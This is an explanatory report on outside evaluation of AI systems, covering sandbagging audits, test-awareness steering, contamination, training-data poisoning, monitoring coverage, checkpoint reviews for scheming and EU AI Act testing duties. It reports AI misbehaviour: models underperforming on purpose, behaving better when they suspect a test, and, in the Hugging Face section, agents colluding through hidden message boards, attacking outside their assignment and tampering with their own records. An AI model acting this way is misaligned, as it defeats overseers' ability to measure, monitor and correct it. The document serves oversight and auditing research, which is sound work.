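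Any planted aim may also be easier to find than one that emerged gradually during ordinary training, which may be more diffuse. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal representations.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model is *sandbagging* when it hides what it can do, for example by giving wrong answers in a test of dangerous capabilities. Unlike a refusal, this looks like an honest attempt to the tester. Researchers at UK AISI and elsewhere tested whether outsiders could detect it (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

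A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to decide which ones were sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Two were sandbagging, one on many tasks and the other only on a set of computer security challenges. Two of the other three had harmless quirks, such as frequent double negatives, that might raise suspicion.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could use prompts, transcripts and activations, but couldn't train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed" was one of the two sandbaggers. One of the models it suspected was a small, honest model that the team already had for comparison, copied and given extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had expected a larger model to do better, so it put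 the chance that this one was sandbagging at 95%.

In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. The table combines the results of both phases with experiments the researchers ran after the game.

| Detector | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Black-box | Missed the broad sandbagger; cast suspicion on honest models |
| Prompts meant to raise performance | Black-box | Honest models often improved as much as sandbaggers |
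| Deception probes | Activations | High scores for the broad sandbagger, none of use for the narrow one; quirks caused false alarms |
| Training on one correct example of the same task | Fine-tuning | Restored both sandbaggers' performance; some honest models improved too |
| Training on an example of another task | Fine-tuning | Worked on the broad sandbagger but not on the narrow one |
| Training the model not to refuse | Fine-tuning | No improvement |
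| Adding random noise to the weights (after the game) | Weights | Small and unreliable improvements |
| Sparse autoencoders (after the game) | Activations | Some suspicious features, but an ordinary model showed a misleading one too |

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the probe calculates

score = w · h + b

where w and b are numbers that it has learned from labelled examples. The blue team recorded activations while each model made statements under instructions to act as an honest or a dishonest character. A high score on a later answer meant that the activations resembled those of the dishonest character. The probes gave the right warning about the broad sandbagger, and the researchers considered them arguably the best method of the first phase. But the blue team had no good way to confirm that a high score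 meant deception on a new task, and it gave them little weight.

Fine-tuning helped the blue team identify the broad sandbagger and made the team less suspicious of one honest model. But the team now misclassified the narrow sandbagger, the only model it had classified correctly before. It had run out of time to train that model on the security challenges, and training on other tasks had not changed the model's score on them. The team ended with two of the five models classified correctly.

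After the game, the researchers found that training on one correct security example would have raised the narrow sandbagger's score by about 35 percentage points. The model had been hiding only about 13 points, so some of the gain would have come from ordinary learning. An honest model gained 10 points on a difficult science test in the same way. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, and the size of the increase doesn't show how much it was underperforming.

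Sandbagging turned out to be easier to remove than to detect. Removal may be enough for a tester who only wants to know what a model can do. The tester can fine-tune every model on a correct example before testing it and report the higher score, whatever the reason for the increase. Taylor and colleagues recommend this in the short term. It requires fine-tuning access, which a developer can offer without revealing the weights.

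The method also needs a correct example, and for open-ended work such as scientific research there may not be one. The evidence is limited to one blue team and, in the main game, two sandbaggers made from the same original model. Both had learned directly to underperform. A model that chose to underperform for its own reasons might reveal this in its reasoning, which would make it easier to catch, or it might resist the training. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, transcripts and prompting exposed one of two sandbaggers without any false accusations.

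### Good behaviour that depends on noticing a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Testers who can read its written reasoning can look for remarks such as "this is probably an evaluation". Hobbhahn (2025) reported rates of such remarks in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*: 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by trial and reward. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" to find out how their work would be scored.

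But counting such remarks doesn't show whether the awareness affected the model's behaviour, because a model may recognise a test and still do what it would have done anyway. To find out, testers have to change the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the test the same.

Testers can edit a model's reasoning to see whether remarks about being tested affect its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment that the firm, which tests models for deception, ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The testers measured how often o3 took covert actions, such as concealing relevant information. When they removed its remarks about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they instead inserted such remarks, in the reverse experiment, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So o3's good behaviour depended partly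 on reasoning that it was being tested. The experiment doesn't use activations, but it does require editing the model's reasoning before it continues, which ordinary customers can't do.

Some awareness never appears in the reasoning, and for that testers need activations. The usual method has four steps.

1. Write pairs of prompts that are alike except that one looks like a test and the other like real use.
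2. Record the activations for each prompt at a chosen layer, and subtract the average for real use from the average for tests. The difference, v, is a direction associated with being tested.
3. To read the model's awareness, measure how far its activations point in that direction during an evaluation.
4. To alter it, subtract a multiple of v from the activations as the model works, so that h becomes h − αv, and run the same evaluation again.

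The last step is called *steering*. If a model breaks the rules in 1% of ordinary runs and 6% of steered ones, it is probably less safe than it looked in the ordinary runs.

Anthropic has used both reading and steering on its own models. According to Apollo Research, Claude Mythos Preview said it suspected a test in 0.8% of cases, while its activations showed unspoken suspicion in 6.5%. A newer tool, the *natural-language autoencoder*, turns activations into a written description. Its descriptions showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time, although the model had never expressed any. When Anthropic suppressed the representations of being tested in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

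Based on such results, Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should assume that awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. It wants them to have access to the model's raw reasoning, its activations, and versions with fewer safeguards, and to be able to fine-tune it. If a developer steers a model in its own tests, outsiders should be able to steer it too.

Apollo Research evaluates models for AI companies, so it has an interest in wider access. Its last request is still hard to dispute, because outsiders can't check results obtained by steering a model unless they can steer it themselves. The general assumption goes further than the evidence. Awareness of being tested clearly mattered for o3's covert actions, but there is little reason to think it affects whether the CV screener misreads a qualification. It is most likely to matter when the model has learned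 that testers reward one kind of behaviour and it could behave differently without being caught.

Steering can also make a model appear to have problems it doesn't have. In AuditBench, models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Suppressing test awareness might likewise make a model behave worse by disrupting something else. Testers can check for this by shifting the activations equally far in a random direction. If misbehaviour rises by the same amount, the increase was not caused by suppressing awareness.

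The dependence on models' written reasoning is also a weakness. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that much of what people know about sandbagging comes from reading that reasoning, and warns that competition may push developers towards designs whose reasoning people can't read. Activations would then be the main evidence left, with less text to check them against.

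### When queries do as well

Most evidence for tools that read activations comes from models with planted behaviours. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three of these tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They first had an AI agent look for odd responses and find their causes by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused it.

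Another agent then had to predict whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. It saw the original conversation, and in some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions in tests on two models, using agents from three companies. The result is more credible because Karvonen was also the lead author of the work on activation oracles.

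The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly described the feature as causing the behaviour in 0.6% of cases. An auditor who learns that a CV screener represents "maternity leave" internally still doesn't know whether it lowers the score. The auditor could test whether the wording matters by replacing the phrase with "sabbatical" and running the CV again, which requires only queries. Karvonen and colleagues spent about one or two dollars on each full investigation.

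They didn't test steering, because it would have let the agent run something close to the real experiment instead of predicting its result. Their findings therefore count against reading activations to explain ordinary behaviour, but don't apply to the steering tests of evaluation awareness.

Queries can be even more powerful on small models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability from 25 facts about a patient. They made 24 flawed copies, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. Using only the models' predictions, GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

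It also reported many problems that a check didn't confirm. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, while 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model. A conventional program found every planted flaw, although Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which kinds to look for.

Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two of the models. Its description then accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the models' predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. Neither model had a planted flaw, so this doesn't show whether weights would help an auditor find one. It does suggest that a tester can describe a model with 25 inputs quite well without its weights. If the CV screener were a simple formula that scored years of experience and a few qualifications, an auditor would have little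 need for its weights.

A language model accepts free text, so testers cannot try every possible input. Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer that knows which queries the testers will use can correct the answers to those queries and leave the underlying fault in place. Access to internals reduces both problems because testers can look for a fault without first guessing the exact input that triggers it.

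In some kinds of network, a deliberate backdoor can be undetectable even to a tester with the weights. The weights also don't contain the employer's hiring criteria or the recruiters' decisions, so a tester can't use them to work out how many women the CV service will put forward for interview. If a tester establishes that the model itself marks down career gaps, they still need the training data and the company's records to find out whether it learned this from its general training text or from past recruiters' ratings, and whether the developer knew.

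## Properties that need training data, records and sight of development

Training changes a model's weights, but nobody can work out from the weights alone which texts caused which effect, what the developer's staff noticed during development, or what they did about it. To find out, a tester needs outside-the-box access, meaning the training data, records of its sources, and some view of how the company develops the model.

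### Test questions in the training data

A model that met a test's questions during training may score well from memory, a problem known as *contamination*. Suppose a model answers 78% of a public test correctly. Its training data contained 30% of the questions, and it gets 98% of those right. Its accuracy a on the other questions follows from

0.78 = 0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70a

which gives a ≈ 69%. That is probably a better guide to how the model will do on new questions.

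To make this calculation, the tester searches the training data for each question, usually by looking for long runs of matching words, and then scores the questions found there separately from the rest. The search must cover all the training data, including the fine-tuning examples, and it will miss paraphrased or translated questions. The difference in scores can also be misleading, because questions that circulate widely online may be easier.

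A tester who has no training data but can see output probabilities can still look for evidence that a model was trained on a public test. Many public tests list their questions in a fixed, arbitrary order. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the list in that order and in 99 random orders. If the model was never trained on the list, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable, so finding that it is the most probable is good evidence of contamination. Any other result means little, because the developer may have shuffled the questions before training.

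Testers can avoid the problem in future by keeping their questions private. This is one reason Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, want protection for evaluators' secrets as well as developers'. A tester who queries a model on the developer's servers normally reveals the questions to the developer. Google DeepMind has tried to prevent this by using cryptographically secure environments in a pilot, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes their assurance that Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. Keeping prompts private protects future tests, but it can't show whether an earlier score was genuine.

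### Groups missing from the data

Suppose the recruitment firm fine-tuned its CV screener on 10,000 past CVs and the ratings that recruiters gave them. People over 55 make up 12% of the applicants it will judge, but only 200 of the CVs, or 2%, came from people that age. If recruiters rated ten of those 200 highly, the model had very few examples of a strong older applicant.

The tester compares the two populations, group by group and for combinations of groups. This requires a record of where each CV came from and when, what job it was for, who rated it, and which CVs the firm threw out. The tester also needs to know which group each person belongs to, and the firm may never have asked. The tester might have to estimate age from graduation dates, and those estimates will be wrong for people who studied late.

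A shortage of examples helps testers decide where to look and how many test cases to collect. It doesn't prove that the screener treats older applicants badly, because the underlying model may have learned enough from its general training. With 50 CVs from older applicants and a true error rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

Nor do the right proportions guarantee fair results. If recruiters habitually marked older applicants down, adding more of their ratings would teach the model the same prejudice more thoroughly. So the tester should also see the instructions that the recruiters followed, and have independent people rate a sample of the CVs again. (The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look after the quality and representativeness of their data.)

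### Personal and protected material

A publisher may want to know whether a developer trained a model on its novels, or a regulator whether the developer used medical records. The simplest test is to give the model the start of a passage and check whether it continues word for word. A long exact continuation is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, although it may have come from a quotation on someone else's website. A failure is much weaker evidence that the text was absent, because models can reproduce only part of their training text and a filter may block that part.

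Output probabilities help a little in determining whether a model was trained on a particular text. Models tend to assign higher probability to text from their training data than to similar text published later, but the difference is usually small for a passage that appeared only once in that data.

A tester can search the training data to confirm that it contains a text, but the developer's right to use that text depends on licences, consent and the terms under which someone copied it. A CV looks the same whether the applicant agreed to its use in training or only sent it in for one job. The tester therefore needs a list of sources with dates, the permission or legal basis for each, and a log of deletion requests. The dates matter because a firm can delete a CV from its files and still be running a model that it trained on that CV earlier.

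*AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US government agency NTIA, cites a comment by the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The Alliance considers it vital for developers to record which copyrighted works they use and how, unless they own the works. Without such records, a dispute may depend on whether the claimant can get the model to reproduce a passage.

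### Poisoned data

*Poisoning* means adding material to the training data to change how the model behaves. The aim is often a backdoor that a certain phrase activates. Much training text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish a page that a developer may later collect.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of documents needed to poison the first, general stage of training did not grow with the model or dataset. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data, which would make poisoning harder as datasets grow. The team, from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, mixing in documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.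 A hundred such documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every size. For the largest model, that was about 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Reading a sample of the data is an impractical way to find so few poisoned documents. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset contains about 260 million documents. A tester who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of coming across a poisoned one, and would have to read about 3.1 million for a 95% chance.

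An automated search of the whole dataset is more promising. The tester can search for rare phrases that recur in otherwise unrelated documents, or for batches of odd documents from a single source, then query the model with and without each suspicious phrase. Checking a short list of candidates is easy, whereas guessing the trigger from queries alone might take impractically long. The tester needs the full dataset, a record of where and when the developer collected each document, and hashes that show whether the files are the ones used in training.

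The models in the experiment were small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple misbehaviour, so the same number of poisoned documents may not be enough for subtler backdoors in much larger models. Souly and colleagues also found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, which is relevant to the recruitment firm because it trains its screener on files that strangers upload.

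### Whether monitoring covers all internal use

Some important facts concern the developer more than the model. AI companies use their own models extensively, including some they never release. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the risks depend on how companies use and govern models internally. Similarly, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the May 2026 frontier risk report from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, for the point that a company's procedures and working habits often matter as much to the risk as the model does.

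One of those procedures is monitoring, in which software, often another AI model, reads what agents have done and alerts staff to anything suspicious. If a developer says that it monitors nearly all internal use, an outsider can't check this by testing the agents or the monitor.

The tester needs a list of agent runs that doesn't come from the monitor, because unmonitored runs won't appear in the monitor's logs. They could pick 300 runs at random from the company's computing bills and look for each one in those logs. If all 300 are there, the rule of three puts the unmonitored share at no more than about 1%. Such a list may not exist, however. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) estimated the monitored share at OpenAI from the company's code, the monitor's settings, internal documents and interviews with about a dozen staff.

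### Warnings and earlier versions

Monitoring has little value if nobody acts on the alerts. A tester can draw alerts at random from the complete list and ask what staff did about each. If staff ignored one in ten, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one ignored alert. Fifty alerts chosen by the company would not give this assurance. Some warnings never become alerts. OpenAI's expert testers felt that the sycophantic GPT-4o was slightly off, and outsiders know this only because OpenAI later wrote about it.

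Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine the later stages of training, when a developer shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned from general text. The developer saves many intermediate versions of the model, called *checkpoints*, during these stages. The proposal has three parts.

| Part | What the tester sees | What it can show |
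|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Answers and raw reasoning from earlier versions | Whether a tendency appeared and later dropped out of view |
| Data inspection | Training examples, tasks, rewards and the model's attempts | Whether training rewarded the tendency, and whether one faulty dataset or many tasks caused it |
| Process review | A log of what staff noticed and what they changed | How far staff trained away the signs of a problem |

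Examining earlier checkpoints of a model may reveal scheming that the final version hides. A scheming model escapes detection only if it avoids visible misbehaviour while people are watching and its reasoning is too obscure for them to predict what it would do unobserved. An earlier checkpoint may not meet both conditions. For example, it might write openly about pleasing its grader in order to keep its goals, while the final version no longer does. Apollo Research considers this likely but is "very uncertain" about it.

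Checkpoint tests are also limited because behaviour seen in a test may never have occurred in training. If the model schemed on its actual training tasks and received high rewards for it, the developer has been teaching it to scheme, but only the training records can show this. To limit the secrets a developer has to reveal, Apollo Research suggests finding two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and inspecting only the training data used between them.

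The process review addresses the problem that two models could pass the same final tests but deserve different amounts of trust because their developers trained them differently. Suppose staff notice a model reasoning about how to fool its grader. They can fix the grader and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or they can train the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. The second response may remove the visible reasoning without removing the tendency behind it. Any one such decision can be sensible, but a long series of them comes close to training the model to look honest.

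This is persuasive as an argument for keeping the log. It is less clear what an assessor should conclude from one, and Apollo Research concedes that nobody yet knows how much of this pressure is acceptable. It also notes that nobody has seen a true schemer emerge outside experiments, so even a tester with perfect access would not know exactly what to look for. (Apollo Research hopes to carry out these assessments itself.)

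### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on computer security tasks when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They reported their findings in August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

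OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many were looking for a way to pass tasks that faults in the test had made impossible. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal answers. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their assignment but thought it would help the group.

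The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and they spoke with nine researchers. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and locked away. The investigation is therefore a nearly pure example of what investigators can learn from records without the model. They learned who took part, in what order, and what reasons the agents gave themselves.

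Records could not show what the agents would have done in different circumstances, so somebody would have to run the model to find out. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes experiments for this, such as telling the model that OpenAI's researchers are watching closely and seeing whether it behaves differently.

The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

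### Could a test of the final version have caught it?

Apollo Research claims that testing the final version could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. That is largely right about preventing this particular attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it might never have had a pre-release test. The harm to Hugging Face also took place during a test, so checking a finished product some months later would not have prevented it.

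According to OpenAI, agents had already been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Someone with access to the training records could have seen this earlier sign and might have asked what would happen if the agents had a stronger reason to cooperate.

The claim goes too far if it means that testing the final version of a model couldn't reveal the tendency. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. A test that gave many copies of Sol impossible tasks and a way to communicate might well have shown that they would join in. Wijk and colleagues also cite METR's frontier risk report for evidence that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks, two months before the attack. But none of this shows that copies of Sol would have started the attack without the research model.

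The result of such a test would have depended heavily on its conditions. A test of a single agent could not have shown agents conspiring with each other. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that block misuse for hacking, and the investigators think those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. A test of the finished service, with its filters on, could have given a good result that didn't apply to OpenAI's internal use of the models.

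Testing can start before a model is finished. UK AISI suggests testing at intervals, for instance when a model in training outperforms the best previous one, and again after major changes to a released system. On that schedule, testers could have examined the research model if OpenAI had told them it existed.

### Access is not evidence

Leading AI companies have since promised outside evaluators access like that of their own staff. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the US think tank Brookings, discusses how to make the results useful. Even an evaluator working in a company's offices may see records that are incomplete or that the company selected.

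The Hugging Face investigation shows how much the selection of transcripts can matter. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could use this sample to study how agents attacked, but not to determine what share of agents refused, because agents that stayed away were less likely to be in it. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set.

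They then tested how complete their set was by taking 100 random messages and looking in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, though parts of many transcripts were missing. The method works because the messages and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

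Even a complete record can be false. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts in which the agents had tampered with the record of their own actions. All these cases were small trials, but the investigators couldn't rule out better-hidden tampering. They also relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time.

Readers of an evaluation face a similar problem, since they rely on the evaluator's report. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that even rigorous evaluations offer little insight if reported selectively. It asks auditors to disclose who they are, what they examined, their methods, their access, what protected the integrity of the process, and how others can review the work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, do much of this in a few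 lines. They state that they saw only Anthropic's own report, and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review but removed nothing. Readers can therefore tell that they assessed Anthropic's reasoning and did not check its facts.

Evaluators produce evidence when they use their access to test a specific claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls for evaluators to verify or refute developers' safety claims. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about *subversion*, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods people use to align or control it. The table adds examples of how a tester might check each one.

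| Claim | Possible check | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave no incentive for subversion | Search the model's attempts at training tasks, along with their rewards | High rewards for deceiving the grader |
| Strong tests suggest no tendency towards it | Compare the published tests with a full list of those run | An unfavourable test that the developer left out |
| The model never attempted it in internal use | Compare the monitor's logs with a separate list of runs, and follow up alerts | An attempt, or a whole class of runs that nobody monitored |
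| Someone would detect subversive reasoning | Plant examples for the monitor to find | Planted examples that go unnoticed |

In November 2026 Apollo Research announced a pilot at OpenAI that will examine these four areas (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*). The third claim may be the hardest to support because it includes the word "never", which a clean sample of runs can't establish.

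## Who must test a high-risk system under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a company that offers a *high-risk* AI system, such as a hiring tool, to test it before putting it on the market. The company usually runs these tests itself and judges its own results. The recruitment firm behind the CV screener, for example, will have a lot to test and document, but no outsider will have to test the screener before employers use it.

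These duties have not started yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the 2024 Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. Systems with a listed use, such as hiring, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

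### How a system becomes high-risk

The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops an AI system (or has someone develop it) and offers it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses the system in its work. For the CV screener, the recruitment firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

High-risk status depends mainly on the system's *intended purpose*. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which defines this as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A system is high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent check under EU product law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software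 for recruitment as a high-risk example.

Because risk depends on use, the testing duty falls on the system and its provider. A general-purpose model can rank applicants, translate recipes or write code, so its developer can't say in advance which mistakes will matter most. The recruitment firm can, because it chose to have the model score job applicants. (The developer has separate duties for the model itself.)

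You can therefore usually classify a system from what its provider wrote about it, without running a test. The screener is high-risk for every employer that buys it, whereas New York's bias-audit law can cover it at one employer but not at another.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and EU data protection law counts automated evaluation of someone's performance at work as profiling. Scoring applicants almost certainly counts too, so the firm probably couldn't claim the exemption by arguing that its screener only prepares the recruiter's decision. A tool that only put CVs into a common layout might be exempt, although its provider would still have to document why it considers the tool exempt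 and register it.

General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a company that gives one to every employee. Personnel staff still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some use it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. It is unclear whether this turns the assistant into a hiring system. If it does, many ordinary employers could become providers with full testing duties. An AI agent might even start doing high-risk work without anyone deciding that it should.

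The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists intended purpose, agentic systems and the Article 6(3) exemption among the guidelines' topics. Providers may find the exemption narrower than they expect, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The comment period closed on 23 July 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

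### What the provider has to test

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The recruitment firm must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. Recruiters might, for example, misuse the screener by reading only the top ten names.

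The firm must test the screener before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set beforehand. Suppose it requires 95% confidence that the screener misreads at most 2% of CVs. It tests the screener on 600 CVs and finds six misreadings. The observed rate is 1% and the upper confidence limit is just under 2%, so the screener passes. With seven misreadings, the limit would be about 2.2% and the screener would fail.

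Setting the threshold in advance stops the firm from choosing one that fits the result. However, the Act doesn't specify an acceptable error rate or level of confidence. The threshold must suit the system's purpose, and the firm decides what is suitable, though an authority may later disagree.

Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. The provider must also look for biases and gaps. For example, the firm would have to notice if too few of its fine-tuning CVs came from people over 55, and work out how to deal with the gap if it prevented compliance.

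Testing for bias may require sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnicity or health. Article 4a, which the July amendments added, allows providers to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Other data, including synthetic data, must be inadequate for the task, and the provider must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Nobody else may have access to it. Read literally, this last condition would stop the firm from showing the data to an outside auditor. (Age and sex are not among the special categories of data that Article 4a covers.)

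Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The firm must state the screener's accuracy in the instructions for use. It must also make the screener resilient to errors and attacks, including, where appropriate, poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to mislead the model, such as a CV with hidden instructions to award full marks.

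The firm may also want to try the screener on real applicants before selling it. The Act mostly exempts research and testing before release, but it covers testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr notes that Article 60 allows this testing for high-risk systems, subject to a testing plan, registration, official oversight and the informed consent of the people involved. The rules are less clear if the firm gives a new version to some existing customers to compare it with the old one. An authority could regard this as research or as putting a modified system into use.

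### What remains for the employer

The employer has no general duty to test the screener. Under Article 26, it must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the screener, monitor its operation and keep the logs the employer controls for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the screener poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

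The employer must also make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty could cover the file of hiring criteria it uploads. If the file contains a preference for continuous employment, the firm's tests with other criteria would not have revealed the effect on parents who took time off.

Article 26 does not require the employer to calculate what share of men and women finally get interviews. The employer may investigate bias but does not have to, and Article 4a now lets deployers use sensitive data for this under the same conditions. An employer that complies with a New York-style audit rule could therefore learn something that the EU's deployer duties would not require it to find out.

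### Who checks the provider's work

Before sale, a high-risk system must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 determines whether the provider carries out the assessment itself or needs a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated to do it.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | Provider |
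| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider or notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in other cases | Notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

For the CV screener, the firm follows the internal procedure in Annex VI. It checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the screener. It must keep the documentation for ten years, and an authority may ask to see it.

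The procedure for notified bodies is much more demanding. The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes a sequence of powers.

1. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation.
2. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data that it needs for its task, possibly through a remote connection.
3. It may ask the provider for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
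4. As a last resort, it may get access to the trained model, including its parameters. It must first have exhausted all other reasonable means, and it must give reasons for its request.

The notified body can also visit the places where the provider develops and tests its systems, and it returns for periodic audits. Because the provider chooses the notified body, it might look for a lenient one, but it must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another.

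This order makes sense for checking a medical device's accuracy, where data and good tests will usually be enough. It is less suited to finding faults that someone has concealed. A notified body can examine the weights only if it has reason to think that other methods are insufficient, and a well-hidden backdoor may not give it that reason. Annex VII also doesn't settle how to get access when a company other than the provider owns the model.

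The notified body always evaluates the provider's evidence for these systems, but it has to run its own tests only if it finds the provider's tests inadequate. For most listed uses, including hiring, the Act requires no outside evaluation or test before sale. The recruitment firm can still hire an independent tester, and a cautious employer might insist on one.

The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to hiring and the other self-assessed uses under Article 43(6), without going through the full legislative process. It would have to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

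### When a change requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. This means a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A small software change can therefore require a new assessment, while a large one may not if the provider already planned and assessed it.

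Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a screening system for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department later uses the system to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are probably substantial, so the retailer would become the provider of the modified system and would have to assess it.

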